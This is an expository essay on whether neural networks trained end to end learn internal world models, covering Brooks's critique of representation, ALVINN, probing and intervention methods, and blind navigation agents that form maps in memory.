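# Do end-to-end trained networks contain world models?

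## Brooks's claim and the networks that test it

A world model is an internal representation of the state of an environment. A chess program that stores which piece is on which square has one, and so does a delivery robot with a floor plan in memory. In a stronger sense, a world model also represents how actions change that state, so the chess program could work out what the board would look like after a move it has not made. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reserve the term for an approximation of the environment's transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. A learned floor plan would meet Zhu's definition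 but not the stricter one, because it does not represent how the robot's actions change its position.

In the first decades of artificial intelligence, engineers who wanted a machine to have a world model wrote one. The usual example is Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI around 1970. A computer turned Shakey's camera images into statements in formal logic and added them to a central description of the rooms. A planning program then used that description to search for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. The rooms were carefully lit and contained only large painted blocks.

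Neural networks that learn from examples have no part built to be a world model. Researchers nevertheless report finding maps, board positions and plans inside some of them. Before most of these networks existed, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked pointedly whether structures like these amount to world models, and whether an intelligent machine needs a world model at all.

### What Brooks claimed

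In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks concluded that, at the level of very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world "get in the way" and a machine does better to use the world as its own model. He also hypothesized that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems".

The conclusion is based on experience with simple robots. A year earlier, in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) had argued for it on the grounds that the world is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so a robot that senses it "appropriately and often enough" has little use for a copy. A copy also commits the designer to one description of the scene, when the right description depends on the task. A monkey needs to know about boxes and heights to reach some bananas, but it needs different information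 to tell whether they are rotten.

The hypothesis goes further and concerns how engineers divide a system into parts. Traditionally, they divide it by function, so that one module perceives, another plans and another acts, and each passes a description of the world to the next. No module produces behaviour alone. Brooks instead divided systems by activity, so that each part connects sensors to motors and produces a behaviour by itself. The word "bulkiest" limits the hypothesis. Brooks held that evolution had spent most of its time on moving and sensing in a changing environment, and that language and expert reasoning came quickly once those were in place. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *Brooks* interpret the word as a concession that representation may be fine for language, problem solving and memory. That seems a fair reading, and it means a world model in a system that plays chess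 or writes prose would not automatically contradict him.

His first robot, Allen, had no central model. Three layers of control ran at once, and none of them kept a map or gave another layer a description of the room. Allen sensed distances with sonar and measured how far its wheels had carried it. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, weakening with the square of the distance, and added the forces to get a direction of travel. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then move away. The second layer made it wander by picking a random heading about every ten seconds and adding that to the push from the obstacles. The third made it explore by finding distant places with the sonar and steering towards them. Because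 the lower layers could push the robot off course, the third layer used the wheel measurements to check where it had actually gone and sent down corrections.

In section 5.1 of the 1991 paper, "No representation versus no central representation", Brooks considered whether Allen lacked representations altogether or only a central one. His firmer claim is that nothing in the robot is central. It is a collection of competing behaviours, and an observer who sees a coherent creature reads central control into it. Brooks also claimed that even a single layer contained no representations of the traditional sort. One process passes a number to another, and the number means something only to a person who looks at the state of both. He allowed that an "extremist" might call this an implicit representation, because some mapping from the whole system to the outside world could always be defined. He declined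 to call it a representation because these numbers involve no variables to fill in, rules to select or choices to make.

Brooks used the term "representation" inconsistently. In 1990 he called Allen's repulsive forces an "internal representation", and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) collects passages in which he moves between rejecting all representation, rejecting only explicit representation, and accepting "partial models of the world". This inconsistency matters for testing his claim, because an implicit representation that an observer can recover through a suitable mapping is very close to what researchers now look for in trained networks.

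### "It isn't connectionism"

Later in the 1991 paper, in a short passage headed "It isn't connectionism", Brooks distinguished his work from those networks. Connectionism was the programme of explaining intelligence through networks of simple, similar units joined by connections of varying strength. Readers might have taken Brooks for an ally because his controllers were also networks of simple processors. But connectionists used uniform units and connected them densely, hoping that the right connections would produce intelligence. Brooks's units were sparsely connected, and each was different and designed for its job. Connectionists also seemed to hope that distributed representations would arise spontaneously in their networks. Brooks had no such hope, because he believed that representations are not necessary and "appear only in the eye or mind of the observer".

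That sentence contains a prediction and a philosophical thesis. The prediction is that a network that does not need representations will not develop them, which anyone can check by training a network and examining its internal numbers. The thesis is that representations exist only for observers. If that is right, a researcher who reads a map out of a network's internal numbers has shown only that the researcher can use them as a map, and the network may be using them differently. Answering Brooks therefore also requires changing the numbers and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes to match, which is why the experiments in this field pair probes with interventions.

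*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) sets out the hope that Brooks dismissed. The obvious way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit, which Hinton and colleagues called a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for gorillas and chimpanzees overlap, the changes that store this fact also raise the network's estimate that gorillas like onions, with no separate rule for reasoning by similarity. Such a network is harder to interpret because, as Hinton and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't store a particular item in any particular place.

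A representation can be both distributed and central. It is distributed if it is encoded across many units, and central if many behaviours rely on that same encoding. For example, a map spread over five hundred units would be central if route-finding, obstacle avoidance and exploration all used it. Hinton and colleagues also expected distributed patterns to sit inside separate modules for different kinds of content, so connectionism as they described it still included internal organisation.

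### How a network learns to drive

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. The units of the first layer take their values from outside, for instance from the brightness of each patch of a camera image. Every later unit multiplies the values that reach it by the strengths of the connections, called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

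Here the x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights, b is a constant belonging to the unit, and a is the unit's activation. A negative weight means that the sending unit inhibits the receiving one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. Knowledge of a city that never changes could therefore be stored in the weights, but a record of the agent's current location has to be in the activations.

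To train a network, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and uses an algorithm called back-propagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Training is end to end when this process adjusts the whole network at once for its final output, with no hand-specified stages in between. A conventional self-driving system might first find the lane markings, then plan a path, then turn the wheel, with engineers defining success for each step. An end-to-end system learns to produce the steering command directly from the camera image.

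The 1991 passage on connectionism includes the remark that no connectionist had ever driven a real robot in a real environment, but one had done so by the time the remark appeared in print. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, as Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1989), a paper from a November 1988 conference. The network was tiny, with 1,217 input units: 960 for a coarse camera image, 256 for a laser range finder, and one indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right and one that encoded the brightness comparison for use with the next image. Multiplying the layer sizes gives roughly 36,600 connections.

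Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images. For each image, the desired output was a small hill of activation centred on the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. After forty passes through the images, which took about half an hour, the network came within two units of the right answer on about 90% of new artificial images. It drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Colleagues had needed many months to write road-following software by hand that drove comparably well, although their software drove twice as fast.

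When all the training roads had the same width, a typical hidden unit in Pomerleau's network learned to respond to one to three whole roads at particular positions in the image, and to favour the matching steering directions. When the widths varied, one unit that Pomerleau examined responded only to the left edge of the road. It supported a broad range of steering directions, because the position of one edge does not fix the centre of a road of unknown width. Other units, tuned to the right edge, would have to supply the missing information. Pomerleau wrote that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features of the image mattered.

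In a modest sense this representation arose by itself, since training produced activations that carried information about where the road lay. But Pomerleau found it by inspecting diagrams of the weights and drawing sketches to interpret them, which is close to what Brooks meant by the eye of the observer. One of Pomerleau's own tests supports caution about such interpretations. The weights from the range finder also showed a sensible pattern, in which obstacles outside the expected road raised a unit's activation and obstacles inside the road lowered it. Yet when he replaced the range finder's input with a constant image free of obstacles, the van drove no worse, so its driving on those roads did not depend on the pattern.

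ALVINN did not have a world model in the stronger sense. It kept nothing from one image to the next except the one brightness signal, and it did not predict what turning the wheel would do. At a fork it could output two conflicting directions and swing between them. Pomerleau hoped to add a map for planning routes, which would have been a designed model in the old style.

Later networks of the same type were much larger but worked on the same principle. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at the chip maker NVIDIA on human steering alone. They found the outline of an unpaved road in the activations of its early layers, although they had never trained it to detect outlines of roads. An image of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. They had designed the last three layers to act as the controller, but they reported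 no clean break between the layers that extract features and the layers that steer. Such a network has no separate map module for an investigator to inspect.

### Agents and sequence models

Steering by imitation is only one way to train a network end to end. Many of the systems that researchers have examined for world models learn from reward instead, by trying actions and strengthening those that lead to a higher score. What such an agent learns is a policy, a function from what it has observed to what it does next. Zhu writes this as

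aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, g)

which says that the agent draws its action at time t from a distribution π that depends on its task g and on its history hₜ, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The history makes an important difference from ALVINN. An agent that can carry information forward in its activations could, in principle, assemble a map from many separate glimpses, or from no glimpses at all if it can feel its own movements.

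Some agents of this kind have a separate module that predicts what each action will do, which they use to plan. An agent built without such a module is called model-free, whatever it learns in training. Richens and colleagues present the success of model-free agents as largely confirming Brooks's view, but they also cite growing evidence that these agents may learn implicit world models, meaning models that no part of the network was set aside to hold.

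A sequence model learns from recorded sequences instead of from reward. It receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next item, and back-propagation then adjusts it to assign more probability to the item that actually came next. The items can be moves in a board game, turns on a taxi route or, in a language model, tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model first converts each token into a list of activations, which in OpenAI's GPT-3 is 12,288 numbers long, as Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Predicting the next item does not explicitly require a model of whatever produced the sequence, but having one may make prediction easier. For example, keeping track of where the pieces are would help a network predict legal chess moves from a list of earlier moves, but the network might also do fairly well with local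 rules of thumb.

### Three claims in one slogan

People often summarize Brooks's position by saying that intelligent behaviour needs no designed central model of the world. This summary conflates three claims.

- The design claim: nobody has to design a model. Engineers can leave it out and still get competent behaviour.
- The centrality claim: nothing central has to exist. Whatever the system knows about the world can lie scattered among its behaviours, with no common store that they all consult.
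- The existence claim: no model has to exist at all, whether designed or learned, central or scattered.

The existence claim is the strongest: it implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. A network that learned a single map during training and used it for everything would be a good example for the design claim, but it would also be exactly what Brooks did not expect to see. Allen satisfies the design and centrality claims. Whether it satisfies the existence claim depends on whether a sonar echo turned into a repulsive force counts as a very small model.

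ALVINN supports the claim that nobody has to design a model, but not the much stronger claim that nobody has to design anything. Pomerleau wrote no road detector, but he wrote the program that drew the artificial roads and put a good deal of knowledge about roads into it. A later version learned from a human driver's responses in under five minutes, according to *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, though somebody still had to choose the sensors and the form of the answer. Brooks has since made the same point about end-to-end learning in general. He argues that speech recognition improved once researchers threw out their explicit models of phonemes, the sound units of a language, but that people still decided what the two "ends" were and engineered how the raw signal reached the network.

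ALVINN provides little evidence about centrality, because it had only one job and so no second behaviour that could share a model. On existence, it shows that a network can follow a road without any model of how the world changes. That result holds for a slow van on a campus path, but it might not hold for a task in which the relevant facts are out of sight or a wrong move cannot be undone.

Each of the three claims says that something does not *have* to be there. One competent system without a model is therefore enough to establish the existence claim for its task, whereas a network that contains a model shows only that training produced one, and another network might have managed without it. Brooks's expectation about connectionist networks is easier to refute. He had no hope that representations would arise in them unprompted, and a single clear case in which a representation demonstrably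 drives the behaviour would show that he was too pessimistic.

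## How to tell whether a network contains a world model

Researchers disagree about what a clear case would look like, partly because they use the term "world model" loosely. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), the phrase "often names an ambition more than a well-specified object". A stricter definition has to rest on what an investigator can do to a network, which is mainly to read its activations and to change them.

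### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple function that an investigator trains to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose the question is whether a robot's control network keeps track of where the robot is. The investigator runs the finished network many times and records the activations of one layer along with the robot's true position. The next step is to fit a function that turns the activations into the position, and to check it on recordings left out of the fitting. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Most probes are linear:

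x̂ = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c

The h's are the activations, the v's and c are constants the investigator fits, and x̂ is the estimated position.

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

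An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The investigator changes some activations during a run and observes how the output changes. The crudest version, ablation, switches a unit off. This works badly when representations are distributed, because switching off one unit disturbs everything it helps to encode. The problem is worse under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Investigators therefore prefer to edit a pattern across many units. They can remove everything that a linear probe could use to recover a quantity, or shift the activations until the probe gives a different value. They can also copy activations from one run into another, which is called activation patching. For example, they can save activations while a language model completes "The capital of France is" and copy them into a run about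 Germany to see whether the answer changes from Berlin to Paris.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes a typical experiment that combines both methods. The researchers trained networks to solve a cube puzzle and fitted a probe for the colour of each square. They then used the probes to replace the network's representation of the actual cube with that of a different one, and counted the edit as successful if the network's next move was good for the substituted cube. This standard is demanding because randomly damaging the activations would also change the move, but rarely to one that suited the substituted cube, which the network had not seen.

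### Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build a definition out of these methods. Their main example is an imaginary network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room, and they describe it with the following symbols:

- W is the world, here the real living room with the robot in it.
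- α is the observation function, here the camera that turns the room into an image.
- X is the space of inputs, here the camera images.
- Z is the space of activations at some intermediate layer. The first part of the network, f₁, computes them from the input.
- Y is the space of outputs, here the signals to the motors. The rest of the network, f₂, computes them from the activations.
- M is the model, here the robot's position on a simple floor plan.

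Two more functions connect M to the room and to the network. The modelling function φ takes the real room and gives the robot's position on the plan, as a person with a tape measure could. The reader g is a probe that takes the network's activations and gives a position on the same plan.

```
X --f₁--> Z --f₂--> Y
↑         |
α         g
|         ↓
W ---φ--> M
```

The activations contain a world model if both routes from W to M lead to the same place:

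φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right is applied first. If the robot is two metres from one wall and one metre from another, the tape measure gives (2, 1). Photographing the room, running the first part of the network and applying the reader should also give (2, 1), and the two results should match wherever the robot goes. Real networks make mistakes, so the equation only has to hold approximately. When the match is poor, the network may be combining a world model with heuristics, as Li and colleagues note of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

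Both g and φ must come from a class of simple functions that the investigator chooses beforehand. Without that restriction, every network would contain a world model of everything its input reveals. Suppose the layer held a copy of the camera image. A large enough vision program could find the robot in it, so if g could be that program, the copy would count as a floor plan. For g, "simple" usually means linear. It is harder to define for φ, because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li and colleagues suggest accepting functions that a person can understand and describe, but concede that this is vague.

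The definition covers world models only in the weaker sense, since it leaves aside the effects of the robot's actions.

### Models that were already in the data

Even with a simple reader, the equation can hold for uninteresting reasons. If beacons in the living room send the robot its coordinates, and the network receives these as inputs, a probe will probably find them in the next layer too, but the network has only passed them on. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input.

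This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because data can contain a lot of structure before any network processes it. Li and colleagues give the example of word co-occurrence counts, which record how often words appear near each other. Researchers have known for decades that simple linear methods can extract a rough model of word meanings from these counts, including relations like the one between a country and its capital. If a language model's activations reveal where cities are, some of that geography may therefore come from the statistics of its training text, and the same goes for dates. Li and colleagues say more work is needed before such a world model can be called learned. They add that raw co-occurrence counts have so many dimensions that some linear function of them will almost certainly match any model of moderate size, so the interesting finding is that the structure also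 appears in the few directions along which the counts vary most.

Their other example comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Suppose the full state of a system consists of n numbers and a fixed rule F carries each state x to the next. An observer sees only one number at each step:

α(x), α(F(x)), α(F(F(x))), …

A single observation loses most of the state. But by Takens's theorem, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive observations of a system with n state variables together form a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A swinging pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its speed, so five successive readings of the angle are enough. Finding a copy of the pendulum's full state in a network trained to predict the next reading would therefore not by itself show that the network had discovered hidden physics, because writing five readings side by side also produces such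 a copy.

A probe can also cause a false positive by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how often this happens. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of a language model called ELMo. Then they trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. For example, "dog" might have the tag for past-tense verbs wherever it appeared. Knowledge of English wouldn't help with this task, so the probe had to memorize each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

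| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

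*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word one fixed tag, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. This makes the control unnaturally easy for a probe that memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a conflict between two standard checks. Its new type of probe was the least selective of those compared, because it reached 74.48% on random tags, but a comparison using randomly initialized models had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, presents them as a baseline. But a selectivity score depends on the design of the control as well as on the network.

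Li and colleagues propose a related check for their own definition. They would replace the first part of the network with a random function and see whether an equally simple probe could still recover the model. If it can't, the trained network probably does some of the computation needed to get the model from the input. They credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang, though Hewitt and Liang randomized the labels, not the network.

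### Emergent, causal and local models

A world model can also be uninteresting because the training task required it. If engineers trained the vacuum cleaner's network to output the robot's coordinates, nobody would be surprised to find coordinates in the layer before the output. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. If the network output motor signals instead, a model of the robot's position would be emergent in most rooms, since the robot makes the same left turn in many different places. "Emergent" here does not mean that an ability appears suddenly during training. Emergent world models in this sense are close to the spontaneous representations that Brooks doubted.

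Nothing so far requires the network to use the world model. Half of a layer could contain a perfect floor plan while the rest of the network used only the other half. A world model is *causally complete* if its value determines the network's output, so that someone could work out the motor signals from the position on the floor plan alone. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for small networks trained on artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, but they do not expect to find a causally complete model in ChatGPT.

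The weaker term *causal* requires the model to determine only some aspect of the output. One example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The unit cannot determine which character comes next, but it influences the tone of the whole passage.

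Finally, a world model is *local* if it works only for some states of the world. A language model might track the contents of several beakers while it processes a story about a chemistry experiment, but have no comparable model for other kinds of text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If so, finding a world model in one domain is little evidence that the network has one in another.

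### A worked example: readable but not used

A layer with just two units is enough to show why probes and interventions can disagree. Suppose the robot is at (x, y) = (3, 1) and the network stores this as

h = (x + y, x − y) = (4, 2)

Neither unit holds x and neither holds y, so the representation is distributed. A linear probe can still recover both values:

x = (h₁ + h₂)/2 = 3 and y = (h₁ − h₂)/2 = 1

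Suppose that the rest of the network computes the robot's action from the first unit alone. An investigator changes the activations from (4, 2) to (4, 6). The probe now gives a different position, x = 5 and y = −1, but the robot's action doesn't change because the first unit still holds 4. The network uses only the sum of the coordinates, even though the probe can recover both.

A different edit could have misled the investigator into concluding that the network uses x. Changing the activations to (6, 4) makes the probe output (5, 1), which changes only x, and the action may well change too. But the robot would act the same way at (4, 2), where h = (6, 2), because x + y is again 6. The investigator needs to make edits in several directions to find out what the action depends on.

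Li and colleagues' equations do not detect this. In the example, the pair (x, y) determines the action, because knowing both numbers is enough to compute their sum. The pair therefore meets the condition for a causally complete model, even though the network uses only half of the information in the pair. The condition tests whether a model is enough to determine the output, not whether every part of it matters, so an investigator has to check each quantity separately. Whether the model counts as learned is a separate question, because if the input had simply been the numbers 3 and 1, a linear function could have read them from the input.

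### Correspondence and use

Philosophers reached a similar position while trying to explain how brain states could represent anything. One popular theory starts from maps. Dots on a map stand for towns, and dots that are closer together stand for towns that are closer together. A structural correspondence is any mapping that preserves relations in this way. But nearly any collection of objects corresponds to nearly any other of the same size under some mapping, so correspondence alone would make nearly everything represent nearly everything else. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a correspondence can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses it.

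Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on Shea's work to divide this requirement in two. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. Slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could, by chance, match distances between asteroids. The brain might well be sensitive to the distances between its own activity patterns, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

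This criterion directly answers Brooks's claim that representations exist only in the eye of the observer. An observer can map a network's activations to the world in countless ways, but does not decide which of those mappings the network's success depends on. That is a fact about the network, which interventions can help establish.

Williams mainly wants to warn people who find such correspondences in language models. For example, researchers have found that a model's activations for colour words resemble one another in some of the same ways as the colours themselves. The model may be representing colours, or it may be exploiting a match with how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy". Because that usage reflects what the colours look like, the match with real colours could be a side effect. To test this, Williams suggests adjusting the activations to fit one structure better and the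 other worse, then seeing which change improves performance more. This only works where the structures differ. For instance, "Australia" may well appear near "Sydney" in text more often than near "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital.

The test also needs a standard of success, which Williams takes from the network's training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because people would keep writing that. If people had trained it further to give true answers, the same reply would fail.

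Philosophers disagree about how far this warning applies. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that features in language models represent co-occurrence statistics after initial training, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that initial training alone may, in limited domains, select for internal states that are about the world. The dispute matters less for the vacuum cleaner, because it moves around a real room, where an accurate floor plan can directly help it succeed.

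There is also some disagreement about whether a representation must lead to successful behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round, and reliably gets lost, still has a map. Yetman therefore requires a representation to make behaviour robust to small changes in the surroundings, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. This seems right for trained networks, where a good model may feed into a poor controller. Yetman also requires the system to use the information as information. A map used only to soak up spilled milk has an effect, but the effect doesn't depend on the street layout it shows. Likewise, editing a network's activations should change its behaviour in the way we would predict from the edited content.

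### Behaviour as the test

Some researchers judge a network by its behaviour rather than its activations. On this view, a network has a world model if it behaves as though it had one, for example by always predicting correctly what will happen next. Li and colleagues associate this approach with several other researchers, including Vafa and colleagues, who devised behavioural metrics for a model trained on taxi routes. Researchers who use it don't need access to the activations and don't have to decide which readers are simple enough. It also measures what most users care about.

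Li and colleagues object that a lookup table would pass. A program could store every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe together with the resulting board. There are fewer than a million sequences, even counting those that continue after one side has won, so the table would fit easily on a phone. It would predict every board perfectly, but calling it a model of the game would not be helpful.

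The objection refutes the claim that perfect behaviour *is* a world model, but it does less to show that behaviour is poor evidence for one. A lookup table for chess could not fit on any computer, so a system that gets nearly every chess position right must be using a more compact method. That method might still be a collection of local heuristics, and we often cannot tell from behaviour on familiar inputs whether a system is using heuristics or a model. Errors can be misleading too. Millière and Buckner point out that people make mistakes in areas where they are competent, because of limits on memory or attention, and that a network's errors may not always prove that it lacks an ability either.

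Behavioural tests are most informative when they go beyond the training conditions. A network that relies on stored answers or local heuristics should get worse in unfamiliar situations, while one with an accurate model is more likely to cope. Li and colleagues agree that many arguments about world models are really about whether good performance will carry over to such situations. Their definition alone cannot settle that, because a reader that works on ordinary living rooms may fail in a warehouse.

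### The six questions

The claim that a network contains a world model thus combines several claims, each needing different evidence. The first three questions below come from Li and colleagues' definition. The question about transitions covers what they left to future work, the one about unfamiliar conditions comes from behavioural testing, and the last comes from Brooks's use of the word "central".

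1. Is the representation readable? A simple function, of a kind chosen in advance, should recover the state of the world from the network's activations, including on inputs that played no part in fitting it.

2. Is it learned? An equally simple function should fail on the raw input, and preferably on the activations of a random network as well. The finding means more if the training target did not already spell out the state, which is the condition that Li and colleagues call emergence.

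3. Is it used? Editing the represented state should change the network's behaviour as the new state predicts. Random edits of similar size should not have the same effect, and the investigator should test each quantity separately, as the example of x + y shows.

4. Does it cover transitions? The stronger sense of "world model" requires the network to represent how actions change the state as well. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes showing a model part of a sequence and then asking for the outcome under a different action, because a model that has learned only plausible continuations may ignore the change. For networks that run forward by themselves, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter test. A single edit must start the whole intended sequence of later states,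 and changing what a probe gives at the next step is not enough. Networks that engineers build as simulators are meant to represent transitions, but what they represent inside is still an open question until someone looks. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) describes probes of two such simulators trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the state of the game almost as well as nonlinear ones, and interventions confirmed that the simulators used it.

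5. Does it hold out of distribution? The reader should still recover the true state, and the network should still act on it, in conditions that were rare or absent in training. Results will depend on which conditions the investigator tries. A model of a living room might survive new furniture but not a second robot.

6. Is it shared across behaviours? A model is central in Brooks's sense if several behaviours depend on the same one. If the vacuum cleaner has a single internal position, one edit to it should alter how the robot avoids the sofa, which areas it treats as already clean and how it returns to its charger. If the edit changes only the route to the charger, the network may have a separate model for each job, or none at all for the others. A network like that would answer yes to the first three questions and still be organized much as Brooks recommended.

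## Navigation agents that build maps without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained a blind agent, similar to Li and colleagues' imaginary robot vacuum cleaner, to navigate computer copies of real houses. In each episode, the simulator put the agent in an unfamiliar house and gave it a goal, such as a point five metres ahead of the start and two to the left. The agent had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal.

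### What the agent had to work with

At each step, the agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its inputs were the position of the goal, its own position and heading relative to the start, its last action, and a signal that weakened as it neared the goal. It received no information about its surroundings. Many animals work out their position by adding up their own movements, which biologists call path integration. The agent did not have to learn this, because the simulator calculated its position without error.

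Removing vision excludes explanations that are hard to exclude in animals, which may steer by landmarks, stars or smells. The design of the network excludes another, that the engineers built in a map without meaning to. The network consisted of fully connected layers and an LSTM (long short-term memory), a general-purpose recurrent network. A recurrent network computes its memory from the latest observation and its previous memory:

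mₜ = F(oₜ, mₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t and mₜ is the memory, a list of 3,072 numbers that starts empty in every episode. No part of the list is laid out like a floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent with reward alone, over about two billion steps in 483 buildings, and never trained it to draw a map. The reward went up as the remaining walking distance went down, with a bonus for arriving. Walking distance depends on where the walls are, so the reward carried some information about the training buildings. The agent got no reward in the test buildings, so any information it had about their particular layouts had to come from its own movements.

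### Following walls and detecting collisions

In the table, efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failures counted as zero.

| Agent | Success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm with perfect advice | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The Bug algorithm is a simple method that uses no map. It heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets until it gets past. Wijmans and colleagues tested a version that was always given the correct direction to turn, left or right. This version reached every goal without a map, so the blind agent's high success rate is not evidence that it has one. The agent's efficiency is more interesting, because it exceeded the Bug algorithm's even though the agent was given no such advice.

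The blind agent also spent most of its time near walls, although the reward favoured straight routes. This makes sense because it could find obstacles only by bumping into them. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same network in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest routes and did not follow walls. It failed every time in a new house, presumably because it had stored the first house's layout in its weights.

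The agent had no touch sensor, but it could infer a collision when it tried to move forward and its position changed less than usual. A linear probe of its memory identified collisions with 98% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96% accuracy. Their activations fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns. The network must have computed this signal, since a single observation doesn't include the previous position. But Wijmans and colleagues read these units without editing them, so we don't know whether the wall following depends on them.

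To measure how far back the agent's memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at every step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. The 1,000-step figure is approximate because the agent was not trained with a shortened memory. Agents trained with a limited memory from the start did better at the same memory length, but even those with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, did not match the original agent.

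### Giving the memory to a second agent

A long memory isn't necessarily a map, so Wijmans and colleagues tested what the agent's memory contained. They adapted a 1973 experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

In their version, the first agent travelled from the start to the goal. They then copied its final memory into a second blind agent and gave that agent the same start and goal. They had trained the second agent with rewards to use such memories, but neither agent had been in the test houses before. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

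That comparison overstates what the memory contributed. Wijmans and colleagues also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, and others that started with the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the same route. The agents with the real memory beat both groups by 13 points, not 22. Part of the remaining 9 points arises because the second agent was tested only in episodes that the first had completed. Still, 13 points is a large gain, and because the untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, the result shows that the first agent had learned to store something useful.

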